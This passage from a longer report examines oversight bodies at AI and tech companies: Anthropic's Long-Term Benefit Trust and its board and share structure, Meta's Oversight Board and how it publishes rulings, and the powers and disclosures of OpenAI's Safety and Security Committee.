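Outsiders know roughly what these rights are, mostly from the lawyers' account. They don't know how often the trustees have asked for information or how often the company has refused, so they can't distinguish trustees who ask every week and get everything from trustees who never ask.

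### Four seats, three directors

Outsiders have found at least one weakness in the trust's position without any inside information. In early October 2026, loops worked out who had elected each director:

- Common stockholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president.
- Investors with a type of stock called preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi.
- The trust elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan.
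- The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

The trust could elect a majority of the board, but its directors held only three of the six seats. If they had disagreed with the other three directors, Dario Amodei would have broken the tie, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had appointed Narasimhan only on 14 April, so its directors could have held a majority for a few weeks at most before Kreps left.

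This arithmetic counts the directors the trust chooses as a bloc, which they may not be. Directors owe duties to the company and don't have to vote as the trustees want. Still, it is odd for the trust to leave a seat empty for months when choosing directors is its main power.

In the filing, Anthropic describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. That wording is accurate even when one of the seats is empty, but readers who skip the word "authorized" could easily miss that it counts empty seats. Outsiders could see the vacancy but not the reason for it. The trustees might have been searching carefully, disagreeing, or asking people who said no.

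The trust's other appointments reflect better on it. Hastings is the board's lead independent director, according to KSL, and the other two directors the trust chose make up the whole safety and risk committee. This doesn't show what the committee has done, but it means the trust's appointees sit where the board's safety decisions are most likely to come up.

### How the trust's terms became public

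In 2023 Anthropic and its lawyers disclosed three ways to change the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. Until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree on one. The third way was the stockholders' override, which doesn't need the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the last route a "failsafe". It reasoned that nobody gets such an unusual structure right the first time, so there had to be a way to fix it even if the trustees objected. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and more would be at stake.

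That is a sensible reason to have an override, but it doesn't explain why the percentages were secret. In 2024 a post on AI Lab Watch pointed out that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough stock to reach the threshold. The override could influence trustees even if stockholders never used it, since trustees might avoid decisions that would provoke its use. The post asked Anthropic to publish the terms, or at least the percentages, and to announce any changes. It also suggested that an auditor could read the agreement and report on it.

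AI Lab Watch inferred that the Trust's terms were probably weak, because Anthropic would otherwise have little reason to hide them. This is a fair suspicion but not a strong inference, since companies keep many contracts private out of habit and lawyers rarely recommend publishing one without a reason.

Some evidence suggests that the terms were stronger than critics feared. An entry on Longterm Wiki, checked in March 2026, puts the threshold for an override at 85% of voting power, starting a year after the trust's powers had fully phased in. If so, anyone with more than 15% of the votes could have blocked an override. An AI model checked the entry, so it is more of a lead than proof, and the figure predates Anthropic's amended certificate of September 2026. But if the figure is right, disclosing it would have helped Anthropic answer some of the suspicion it faced.

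Part of the legal structure was always available through the certificates that Anthropic files with the state of Delaware. Willison (2026) found that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained past certificates and shared them online. There was no such public copy of the trust agreement.

| When | What outsiders learned | How they learned it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The trust's purpose, first trustees and growing share of the board, and that some supermajority of stockholders could override it | Anthropic and its lawyers described them |
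| By February 2026 | The terms of past certificates of incorporation | A researcher got them from Delaware and shared them |
| September 2026 | A plan to give the founders voting control | People familiar with the plan told a reporter |
| 7 October 2026 | Who elects each director, and that the trust was party to an unpublished voting agreement | A forum user read the latest certificate |
| 26 October 2026 | The trust agreement and the new voting structure | Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public |

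In three of these five cases, someone other than Anthropic supplied the information. The September leak came from The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, which reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve a special class of stock for its founders. Shareholders were therefore deciding who would control the company before the public had any official account of the plan.

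loops complained on 7 October that both the trust agreement and the voting agreement were still secret, and worried that the second might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. loops also guessed that Anthropic might publish them when it filed to sell shares, and thought a delay of a month or two wouldn't be so bad. The guess was right about the trust agreement, which came out 19 days later. Rijo lists the "trust and founder agreements" among the exhibits, along with an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement, but names no voting agreement. Private companies' voting agreements usually end when their shares start trading, so this one may soon stop mattering.

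Anthropic published the trust agreement when it wanted to sell shares to the public, not in response to two years of criticism. A company that never sought a stock market listing could have kept such an agreement private much longer.

### Who can overrule the trustees now?

The filing answered the old question about the override, but it also described a new voting structure that changes who could use it.

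Just before the share sale closes, Anthropic will issue a single share of Class F stock to a company owned by its seven co-founders. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this share will carry 50.1% of the vote on almost everything stockholders decide, however many other shares Anthropic issues. The share's holder will also elect every director the trust doesn't. Employees other than the founders will get Class E stock, which lets them vote on a few specified matters and which they lose if they leave for a competitor.

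If Mowshowitz is right that the founders need the employees' help to overrule the trust, that requirement gives the trustees real protection. But the people who could overrule them would now be the founders and employees acting together, a different group from the one critics worried about in 2024.

Outside investors would have much less power. As long as the Class F share exists, all other stockholders together have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they can't win a majority vote without the founders. Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N stock, which normally has no votes. Investors would also apparently lose the board seat they elect, which Anthropic created in 2023 to keep them represented "into the future".

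Investors would in effect decide the result of a vote only if most of the founders couldn't agree on how to vote. The Class F votes would then be split in the same proportion as the other votes. For example, if 80% of the public's votes favoured a proposal, 80% of the Class F votes would too.

This is good news for someone who worries mainly about pressure from investors, but less reassuring for someone who worries about the founders. If the trustees concluded that the chief executive was acting recklessly, they might elect directors who would dismiss him. He and his co-founders could then ask the employees to help them take away the trust's powers. Anthropic's employees would have a vote, whereas OpenAI's had none in 2023 and had to threaten to quit. Many of Anthropic's employees would also have a financial interest in siding with management.

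Employees might not side with management. They can see much more of the company than investors can, and some joined because of its stated concern for safety. Their Class E stock gives them a vote that could stop the founders from weakening the trust for commercial reasons. This makes employees a second check on such a change, though nobody knows how they would vote.

The trust should become more powerful as the founders leave. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days, while the trust's Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to effectively run Anthropic from then on. But this means the trustees are weakest against the founders while the founders are still in charge and making the decisions the trustees might want to stop.

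Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T stock. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions about the company's public benefit purpose even if the stock went to someone with no commitment to that purpose. But the directors would no longer answer to trustees who had a reason to enforce those provisions.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some listing rules, including the requirement for an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The company is therefore using the trust, which is a check on management, as a reason to relax another check. This may not matter much for the four directors whom the trust elects, but it gives management more influence over the other three.

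All of this was still only planned as of 28 October, when the sale had not yet taken place. The first version of the filing gave no price or number of shares. Anthropic can amend the filing before the sale, so readers should compare the final version with the October one, especially the part about the override.

### What the trust tells the public

Most of the trust's public statements concern new appointments. When Richard Fontaine became a trustee, Anthropic quoted Shah as saying that Fontaine's national security experience would "help guide Anthropic through the complex challenges" of more powerful AI. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic quoted Shah as saying that the trust needed people who understood geopolitical competition. Bernanke promised to contribute in any way he could.

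These statements usefully explain why the trust wanted each person, but they come from the company's own website and make the trustees sound more like advisers than overseers. In the same announcement about Bernanke, Anthropic described the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Trustees can both advise a company and check it, but they have to be willing at some point to stop advising and start replacing directors, and these trustees haven't told the public when they would do so.

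The trustees' longest regular statement is their closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The two-page commentary follows twelve pages in which the company assesses its own progress on five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Publishing a company's self-assessment with comments from its overseers is better than publishing it alone, but two pages on a year's work toward five broad goals leave little room to explain what the trustees thought of any particular decision.

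The DeepMind Health panel also reported once a year, and its criticism was credible partly because readers knew it was free to publish what it liked. Readers of the LTBT's commentary would want to know whether Anthropic can ask for changes to the text, and whether the trustees could publish a critical statement elsewhere.

### Has the trust changed any decision?

The trust has appointed directors, but it has no known record of removing one, publicly opposing management or changing a decision that management had already made. It could still have had a lot of influence in private, but outsiders have no good way to estimate how much.

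Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model, which Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, shows the difficulty. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the filing to mean that the company wouldn't slow down on its own and wanted the whole industry to slow down together. The delay therefore looks like a decision that a trust concerned with safety might have pushed for.

But the trustees could have demanded the delay, approved it when Amodei proposed it, or heard about it after he had decided, and the company would have stopped training in all three cases. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the delay alone whether the trustees influenced it. Anthropic could publish a short account of whether it consulted the trustees before deciding and whether the board voted, without disclosing what anyone said.

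### The case for a quiet trust

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it expected the trustees to deal mainly with extreme events, such as a choice between careful testing for catastrophic risks and being first to market, rather than daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. If no such conflict has come up, even a working trust would have made no visible interventions.

The trustees can also influence decisions without using their power to replace directors. Directors who know they could be replaced have a reason to take the trustees' concerns seriously, and executives who know this may drop a risky plan before it reaches the board. Outsiders would not see that the trust had changed the outcome.

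Private persuasion probably works better in some of these cases, since an executive may defend a plan more stubbornly after a public attack. The trustees also rely on executives for information. If trustees published every disagreement, executives might give them only what the agreement requires. The fall in spoken dissent at the Federal Reserve somewhat supports this worry.

The trustees may also be able to make better use of private meetings than most of the bodies discussed so far, because they depend less on the company. A trustee with a secure reputation elsewhere, such as a former chair of the Federal Reserve, has less reason to stay silent.

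Anthropic presented the trust as an experiment and wrote that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate", so it is reasonable to give it some time. Even AI Lab Watch accepted that some other group might need power over the trustees in case they did something illegitimate, and objected only to the secrecy.

### Why an untested power is hard to believe in

Critics can accept most of this defence and still point out that a weak trust would also publish friendly statements, make appointments and never clash with management. The defence shows that a trust with real power could stay silent, but it doesn't give outsiders a reason to think that this trust has such power.

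How much an outsider can learn from an absence of visible conflict between the trust and management depends on how often they would expect a strong or weak trust to have one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the trust is strong. They assume that a strong trust has a 10% chance of a visible conflict each year and that a weak trust never has one. A strong trust would then have a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of going three years without a visible conflict. After three such years, the outsider should lower their estimate that the trust is strong from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 1), or about 42%.

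That is a small change, but the probability drops to 11% if the outsider thinks a strong trust at a company like Anthropic would have a visible conflict in half of all years. The trust's defenders tend to expect serious conflicts to be rare and private, while its critics expect them to be fairly common and hard to hide. The two groups can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same lack of visible conflict.

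Three years of silence is also weaker evidence against the trust than it seems, because the trust could elect only one director at first and has barely had time to use a board majority. For the same reason, Anthropic can't cite those years as proof that the structure works.

People also disagree about how much credit the trust deserves by default. One commenter under the AI Lab Watch post argued that few boards are very effective, so people should expect this one to be mediocre until they see considerable evidence otherwise. It may be hard for a company to supply that evidence, but that doesn't make the trust any more likely to be effective. Another commenter replied that a body can be ineffective by design or only in practice. The October filing helps a lot in assessing the trust's design, which lawyers can now study, but very little in assessing how the trust works in practice.

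The discussion among lawyers has already changed as a result. In 2024, critics had to ask what the rules were. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed the better question of what would make a commitment to safety last when it seriously conflicts with profit.

Anthropic's reasons for keeping the trustees' conversations private don't apply to some basic facts about how the trust uses its powers, which are also still secret. These include how many requests for information the company refused, how many advance notices it sent, and whether the trustees have ever formally objected to a plan. Publishing these facts once a year would reveal little about what any trustee said. It might sometimes alert the public to a dispute that the trustees were still trying to settle quietly, which is a reason to delay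 a particular figure but not to withhold all of them.

Anthropic wrote of the trust in 2023 that "we are empiricists and want to see how it works". The company and the trustees have presumably learned something about how it works since then. Outsiders know how the trust is designed and who runs it, but almost nothing about how it has worked in practice.

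## How does Meta's Oversight Board publish reasons while keeping its discussions private?

Meta's Oversight Board publishes its rulings with reasons and a summary of any disagreement, but not which members decided a case or what they said to each other. Its record is evidence about how an oversight body can disclose its work, but not about whether such a body could judge a dangerous AI model. The Board mainly reviews decisions about social media posts, and the facts about a model are more technical and sometimes unsafe to publish.

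### One case from appeal to ruling

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short video, apparently made with AI, in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to welcome refugees even if they committed rape. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the councillor and another person reported it and then appealed, but no human at Meta reviewed it. The other person then appealed to the Board.

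The Board can't hear every appeal, so a committee of members chooses cases by majority vote. It selected this case on 21 May 2026 and accepted public comments until 4 June, according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026). Meta also argued publicly, in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), that the video made a claim about some refugees rather than all, seemed intended as comedy, and didn't need an AI label.

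Under the Oversight Board's (2025) bylaws, staff assign each standard case to a panel of five members, chosen mostly at random, with at least one from the region the post mainly affects. The panel reads a statement from the person who appealed, Meta's record of the case and Meta's reasons. It can also ask Meta questions and consult outside experts. The panel then meets in private, and every member must take part and vote.

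Next, the panel drafts a decision and sends it to the whole Board. Under the Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), a majority of all members can send the case to a new panel. The Board had 20 members in July (Oversight Board, 2026), so that would take 11 of them. If the draft might identify someone who hasn't agreed to be identified, Meta gets about three days to check it for personal information but can't change its substance.

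The Board published its decision on 17 September. A majority found the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group, and that Meta should have removed it. A minority thought the video was aimed at the councillor's supposed views, and that political speech deserved more protection.

Members also considered what Meta should have done if the video hadn't been hate speech. The majority would have added a "High Risk AI" label. One minority preferred a milder label, and another wanted Meta to remove the video anyway.

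Meta had seven days to take the video down. The Board's ruling on a post binds the company unless obeying would break the law. Its wider recommendations are not binding, but Meta has to answer them publicly within 60 days. In this case they concerned labels and penalties, and the answer was due by 16 November.

The case took 119 days from selection to decision, longer than the Board's 90-day target, and the video was about ten months old by then. A committee that decides on AI releases could hardly work that slowly. The Board has a faster procedure for urgent cases, with a 30-day limit, but it saves time partly by skipping the full Board's vote.

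### What anonymity protects and what it hides

The charter gives members' safety and their "independent judgment" as the two reasons for keeping a panel's names secret. Safety is easier to defend, because members rule on posts about wars, elections and religious hatred, and some may live near the people they anger. The second reason, independent judgment, is the candour effect.

Members also have some protection from Meta. In *Updates on Oversight Board Membership*, the Oversight Board announced that Meta would no longer take part in selecting members and could not remove them. Meta still appoints the trustees who confirm new members, but those trustees may not dismiss anyone for a ruling. A member who votes against Meta therefore has less to fear than the members of Google's 2019 council, which Google could cancel.

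The anonymity is limited because outsiders who know which region a case concerns can often narrow down who holds the regional seat to a few people. The Board draws its 20 members from seven regions, so each region has fewer than three on average. The member in the regional seat may be the one in most danger.

Readers can sometimes work out the votes too. In the councillor's case, the Board described a majority and two minorities on the labelling question. If all these views came from the five panellists, the majority must have had three votes and each minority one.

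Outsiders can't judge how individual members behave. They can't see whether someone with a conflict of interest sat on a case, whether the same people always side with Meta, or whether the panel outvoted the member who knew the region best. Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* pointed out that even deciding which region a case belongs to can be difficult, for instance when someone in the United States posts about a politician in Central Asia. The Board's code of conduct covers conflicts of interest and when members must step aside, but outsiders have to trust that members follow it.

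Individual members can't fill these gaps, because they must keep cases confidential and may comment on decisions only through joint statements. They can still write about oversight in general. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, for example, Nossel (2026) drew on experience as a Board member to discuss what effective oversight of AI would require.

The right to publish a dissent is also slightly uncertain. Under the bylaws, a decision "will" include dissenting views if the panel can't agree, but under the charter, which prevails if the two conflict, it "may" include them. Changing that word in the charter would remove the doubt, but Meta and most of the trustees would have to agree. Publishing the number of votes on each side and a yearly count of members who stepped aside would also give outsiders more information without naming anyone.

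### When Facebook withheld information

The Board depends on Meta for much of its information. Meta must give the Board basic facts, such as the post and its history, but can refuse further requests that it judges to be unnecessary, technically infeasible or risky for legal, privacy or safety reasons.

Publishing reasons while keeping discussions private can still work well. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) concerns a fake video, viewed more than 700,000 times, of war damage in the Israeli city of Haifa. After the Board asked Meta who was behind the page that posted it, Meta investigated, found that the page's administrators had broken its rules, and disabled three accounts.

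The Board's published reasons also disclosed information that Meta hadn't. Meta uses three labels for manipulated media, and the only detailed public description of them is in the Board's decisions.

Access was much worse for cross-check, a programme that gave posts by certain users extra review before Facebook, as Meta was then called, removed them. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported from leaked internal documents that the programme had shielded many politicians, celebrities and other prominent people from ordinary enforcement. Some users' rule-breaking posts stayed up pending reviews that often never happened. Cross-check covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020.

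The Board had known that cross-check existed, but not how large it was. In January 2021 Facebook had asked the Board to review the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts, and mentioned the programme only when the Board asked whether Trump's posts had gone through ordinary moderation. In its May ruling, the Board asked for a public explanation of cross-check, and Facebook replied that the programme applied to "a small number of decisions".

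After the leak, the Board wrote in its first transparency report, which Lawfare's *General Documents* dates to October 2021, that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". The Board called the omission from the Trump referral unacceptable and reported that Facebook now admitted it should not have used the phrase about a small number of decisions. Facebook agreed to share internal documents and asked the Board for an advisory opinion on the programme.

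The Board published that opinion in December 2022. It found that cross-check seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights, which Meta had told the Board was the program's aim. Meta took more than five days on average to decide what to do about a listed user's post, and harmful posts could spread widely in that time. The Board made 32 recommendations, including that Meta publicly mark the accounts of politicians and business partners who received this protection.

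In March 2023 Meta agreed to carry out 26 of the 32 recommendations at least in part, which allowed the public to learn how the programme worked. But Meta refused to mark the accounts that benefited from it, so the public still couldn't check whose they were.

The Board had questioned Facebook privately about cross-check, but it learned the program's scale from a newspaper. Because it had the right to publish, it could tell the public that Facebook had misled it. This embarrassed the company and gave it a reason to hand over more information. Outsiders don't know whether the LTBT's trustees have the same right.

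### Does Meta do what the Board recommends?

The case of the fake video from Haifa shows how the Board follows up on its decisions. The Board decided the case on 10 March 2026 and made seven recommendations, each with a test for whether Meta had carried it out. Meta replied on 8 May, one day before its deadline. *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, by Mansour, one of the Board's co-chairs, describes Meta's answers.

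| Recommendation | The Board's test | Meta's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Write a separate rulebook for AI-generated content | Meta publishes it | Declined |
| Stop relying on outside partners to flag dangerous misinformation | Meta updates its policy | Already covered by existing work |
| Explain the penalties for not disclosing AI use | Meta publishes the details | Assessing feasibility |
| Show users where content came from | Meta reports on changes to its products | Partly implemented |
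| Invest in better detection tools | Meta confirms their use and shares performance data | Partly implemented |
| Mark content made with Meta's own AI tools | Meta gives the Board a report on how consistently it does so | Partly implemented |
| Apply high-risk labels far more often | Meta creates new procedures and gives the Board quarterly numbers | Assessing feasibility |

Anyone can apply the first three tests by reading Meta's published rules. The last two depend on reports that Meta owes only to the Board, so the public must rely on the Board to read them properly. Even so, writing the tests in advance makes it harder for Meta to declare success later by its own standard. Mansour rejected Meta's claim that its existing work already dealt with the second recommendation, calling that work at best a partial step.

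Meta must reply to a recommendation within 60 days, but it can answer that it is "assessing feasibility" without deciding whether to adopt it. Mansour complains that a few earlier recommendations have stayed in that category for more than two years.

Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Mansour says Meta has implemented 75% of recommendations "in full or in part" since 2021. If the two figures cover the same recommendations, Meta has implemented about 245 of them at least in part.

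MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* says that Meta implemented about 75% of the Board's recommendations but leaves out the words "in part", which makes the record sound better than it is. The Haifa case shows why those words matter. By Meta's own account, it had at least partly carried out three of the seven recommendations, or four if its existing work counts. That gives a rate of 43% or 57%, although Meta hadn't newly completed any of them.

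Meta reports on its own progress, and the Board compares those reports with its own tests. Both have reason to want a high percentage, because Meta wants to look responsive and the Board wants to look effective. The percentage counts clarifying a sentence in a rulebook the same as changing how Meta treats millions of posts, so the Board could raise it by asking for easier changes.

### Rules that Meta changes on its own

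The Board judges whether Meta's decisions fit Meta's own policies and values. Meta can ask for the Board's opinion before it changes those policies, but it doesn't have to.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying outside organisations to check facts in the United States and instead let users add notes to posts. It also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Meta made these changes outside the Board's process. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, argued that the company had been too restrictive.

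The Board sharply criticised Meta's changes to content moderation in April 2025 (Quartz, 2026). It objected that Meta had announced them hastily, departed from its regular procedure, and not disclosed whether it had first studied their effects on human rights. By then the looser content rules had been in force for months, and the US fact-checking programme had just ended.

In January 2025 Meta's executives alone made what were probably some of the company's most important decisions about speech since it founded the Oversight Board. The charter allowed this, although according to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Facebook created the Board because people inside the company accepted that groups of executives shouldn't make such consequential decisions alone.

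### Money, remit and work on AI

Meta pays for the Board through a trust and can't take back what it has given. It contributed $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022. In May 2026 it added money to keep the Board running through 2028. MediaPost, citing Reuters, reported that this contribution was $13 million, less than a tenth of the 2022 amount.

An irrevocable trust protects the money already in it but doesn't entitle the Board to more. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop funding it after that. Its sources also said that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions. But in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair Paolo Carozza wrote that Meta had renewed its commitment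 to refer difficult cases.

Platformer attributes the cuts to Meta's spending on AI infrastructure and its shift from human to automated moderation. There is no evidence that Meta is punishing the Board for its criticism. But members know that Meta will decide whether the Board exists in 2029, and publishing their reasons without names doesn't protect them from that pressure.

The Board has so far continued to criticise Meta. In June 2026 it questioned whether Meta treats people fairly when it bans their accounts (MediaPost, *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, 2026). In October it criticised Meta over a series of moderation failures involving political accounts in the United States and Brazil (IANS, *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*, 2026).

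The Board's remit has large gaps. It can't review private messages or anything on WhatsApp, and its bylaws cover only content created by users. An answer written by Meta's own AI chatbot would apparently be excluded unless a user posted it.

The Board has nevertheless tried to become an adviser on AI. In July 2026 it published a report suggesting that leading AI models might be restricting free expression. In *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, Bell (2026) described the report as an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta. On 1 October the Board announced research on using language models to moderate content, and published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

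These publications carry much less weight than a ruling. The charter requires Meta to obey decisions about posts and respond to recommendations, but it does not bind any other company. According to Quartz, it was unclear in May whether Meta would approve of the Board working for AI companies. Platformer reported that one option was for the Board's trust to break with Meta and set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

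### Do published reasons create pressure or just legitimacy?

Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, which supports the Board's approach, calls for "open-source governance", in which a body publishes its decisions, how it made them and how the company responded. Later cases can then build on earlier ones, and outsiders can find mistakes.

Readers of the councillor's case can compare Meta's argument about "some refugees" with the majority's answer and the minority's objection, and decide which is best. They could not do this with the WilmerHale summary at OpenAI, which described no incidents.

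Critics doubted from the start that this would change much. New America's *Facebook’s Final Charter for Its Content Oversight Board Takes Encouraging Steps* objected in 2019 that Facebook didn't have to explain why it rejected a recommendation. The later 60-day rule partly addresses this objection by requiring a response, although a short and unhelpful one would probably still comply. Accountable Tech's *Move Slow and Fake Things* (2020) attacked the delays in setting up the Board. Facebook had promised the first members for 2019 but didn't name them until May 2020.

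A more serious worry is that careful rulings on single posts make Meta look accountable for decisions the Board never sees. Meta does use the Board this way. Turner's report calls the Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight" that regulators increasingly look to. Meta can benefit from that reputation while declining the Board's recommendations or changing its rules without consulting it.

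Both views can be right, because the Board helps Meta's reputation only if people believe it is independent. Meta therefore has a reason to obey rulings, reply on time and accept a good deal of criticism. It has much less reason to consult the Board on a change it is determined to make, and even less if it stops caring about this kind of reputation. The changes of January 2025 and the shrinking budget suggest that Meta cares less than it used to.

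The evidence that the Board puts pressure on Meta is strongest where compliance is easy or the Board has found something embarrassing. After the cross-check opinion, Meta accepted most of the recommendations but refused the one that would have let outsiders see who had special treatment. Nobody knows how many of the changes Meta would have made without the Board.

An AI company could copy the Board's format fairly easily, with unnamed panels, published reasons and a deadline for the company to reply. It could also copy the Board's narrow remit. A body that published excellent rulings on whether a chatbot should have refused particular requests, but had no say over which models the company trained or released, would be open only about the less important decisions.

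## What is known about how OpenAI's present safety committee decides?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop the company from releasing a model, but unlike Meta's Oversight Board, it doesn't publish its rulings. The best evidence of how it uses this power comes from a few answers its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in court in May 2026. He testified that the committee had formally requested two delays. Outsiders don't know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted, or what worried the committee.

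### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024, six months after the board crisis. Bret Taylor led it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to check the company he ran. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety practices, and it could only make recommendations to the full board.

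*Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman left the committee in September 2024. OpenAI began describing it as an independent oversight committee and made Kolter its chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June.

In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI promised that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The committee would also meet safety staff and get regular reports on tests of current and future models and on monitoring after release. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until the company dealt with its concerns.

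Formally, this is better access than Anthropic's trustees have, because the trustees must ask for most information. But the SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found no public evidence that they have any staff of their own. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). A few part-time directors can't check the work of 200 people, so they must rely heavily on what managers choose to tell them.

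It is also unclear who compiles that information. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the people leading this research all report to its head of safety.

### The two other bodies

The Safety Advisory Group, the staff body that advises OpenAI's leaders, works at an earlier stage than the SSC. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for deciding when a model is safe enough, the group assesses whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can only make recommendations, whereas the SSC can delay a major release, as OpenAI (2025) explained before a summit in Paris.

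The Safety Advisory Group's role may be less secure than it looks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with California and EU rules. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the framework that company publishes, but according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's new framework leaves out the group's responsibilities.

Much less is public about the Mission Advisory Council, to which Korbak and colleagues also addressed their letter. OpenAI's agreement with California gives the council no role. The council is easy to confuse with the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee, which does have a role in the agreement.

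### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object to the change in return for commitments from OpenAI.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as a committee of the nonprofit and requires a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide such matters, not investors' profits. The committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

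Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and those of its committees. He receives everything that its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. This should make it harder for the company to tell its own board about a problem without telling the SSC, but it doesn't help if managers haven't told either board.

The agreements also give officials information that the public doesn't get:

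| Subject | What officials get | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Contract giving the SSC its approval right | California gets a copy and any important amendments | A description |
| Changes to the SSC's authority | Advance notice of important changes | No promised notice |
| OpenAI's progress towards its mission | California can meet senior company staff every quarter and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year | A report at least once a year |
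| A change of control or of the company's mission | California gets 21 days' written notice, the important facts, and more information on request | No promised notice |
| The SSC's meetings, minutes and votes | No stated right to attend or see them | Nothing |

The last row matters most for judging how the committee decides. Neither the memorandum nor the list in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lets officials routinely attend SSC meetings or read the minutes. California's attorney general kept any other legal powers to investigate, so the office could perhaps obtain minutes in a dispute.

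### Why reporting to a regulator isn't enough

Reporting to an attorney general makes OpenAI accountable because officials can question the company and take it to court. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said her office was "not shy" about doing so, according to Not For Private Gain. Under Delaware law, she represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Officials can also read details of a security weakness that would be dangerous to publish. Anthropic's trust has no known equivalent to this oversight by an attorney general.

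But the public has to trust that the attorneys general are doing this well. Not For Private Gain found no public information about how often the meetings happen or what they cover. If the attorneys general say nothing, the public can't tell whether they asked hard questions and got good answers or asked very little. Voters elect both officials but can hardly judge this part of their work without knowing what it involved.

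The officials may also lack the expertise to judge the SSC's decisions. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the major corporate changes that require 21 days' notice. The memorandum provides no similar funding for checking whether the SSC was right to approve a model.

The commitments could also change. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that it wouldn't be surprising if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement to make it easier to sell shares to the public. OpenAI would need California's consent to end the memorandum. The public would have no say, and might not hear about the negotiations until they were over.

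Wired reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had for years stated in its tax filings that the public could see its governing documents and conflict-of-interest policy. When the magazine asked for them after the 2023 crisis, OpenAI replied that it had changed its policy on sharing them.

The nonprofit board's resolution of 15 September 2024 sets out the SSC's authority. The California memorandum quotes a phrase from it, about overseeing safety "with respect to model development and deployment". Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the resolution and the wording of the approval right. It is hard to see what danger publishing them would create, as with the clause that let stockholders overrule Anthropic's trustees.

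### Which decisions are public?

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions it had asked for information before its final review, which had also delayed models. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

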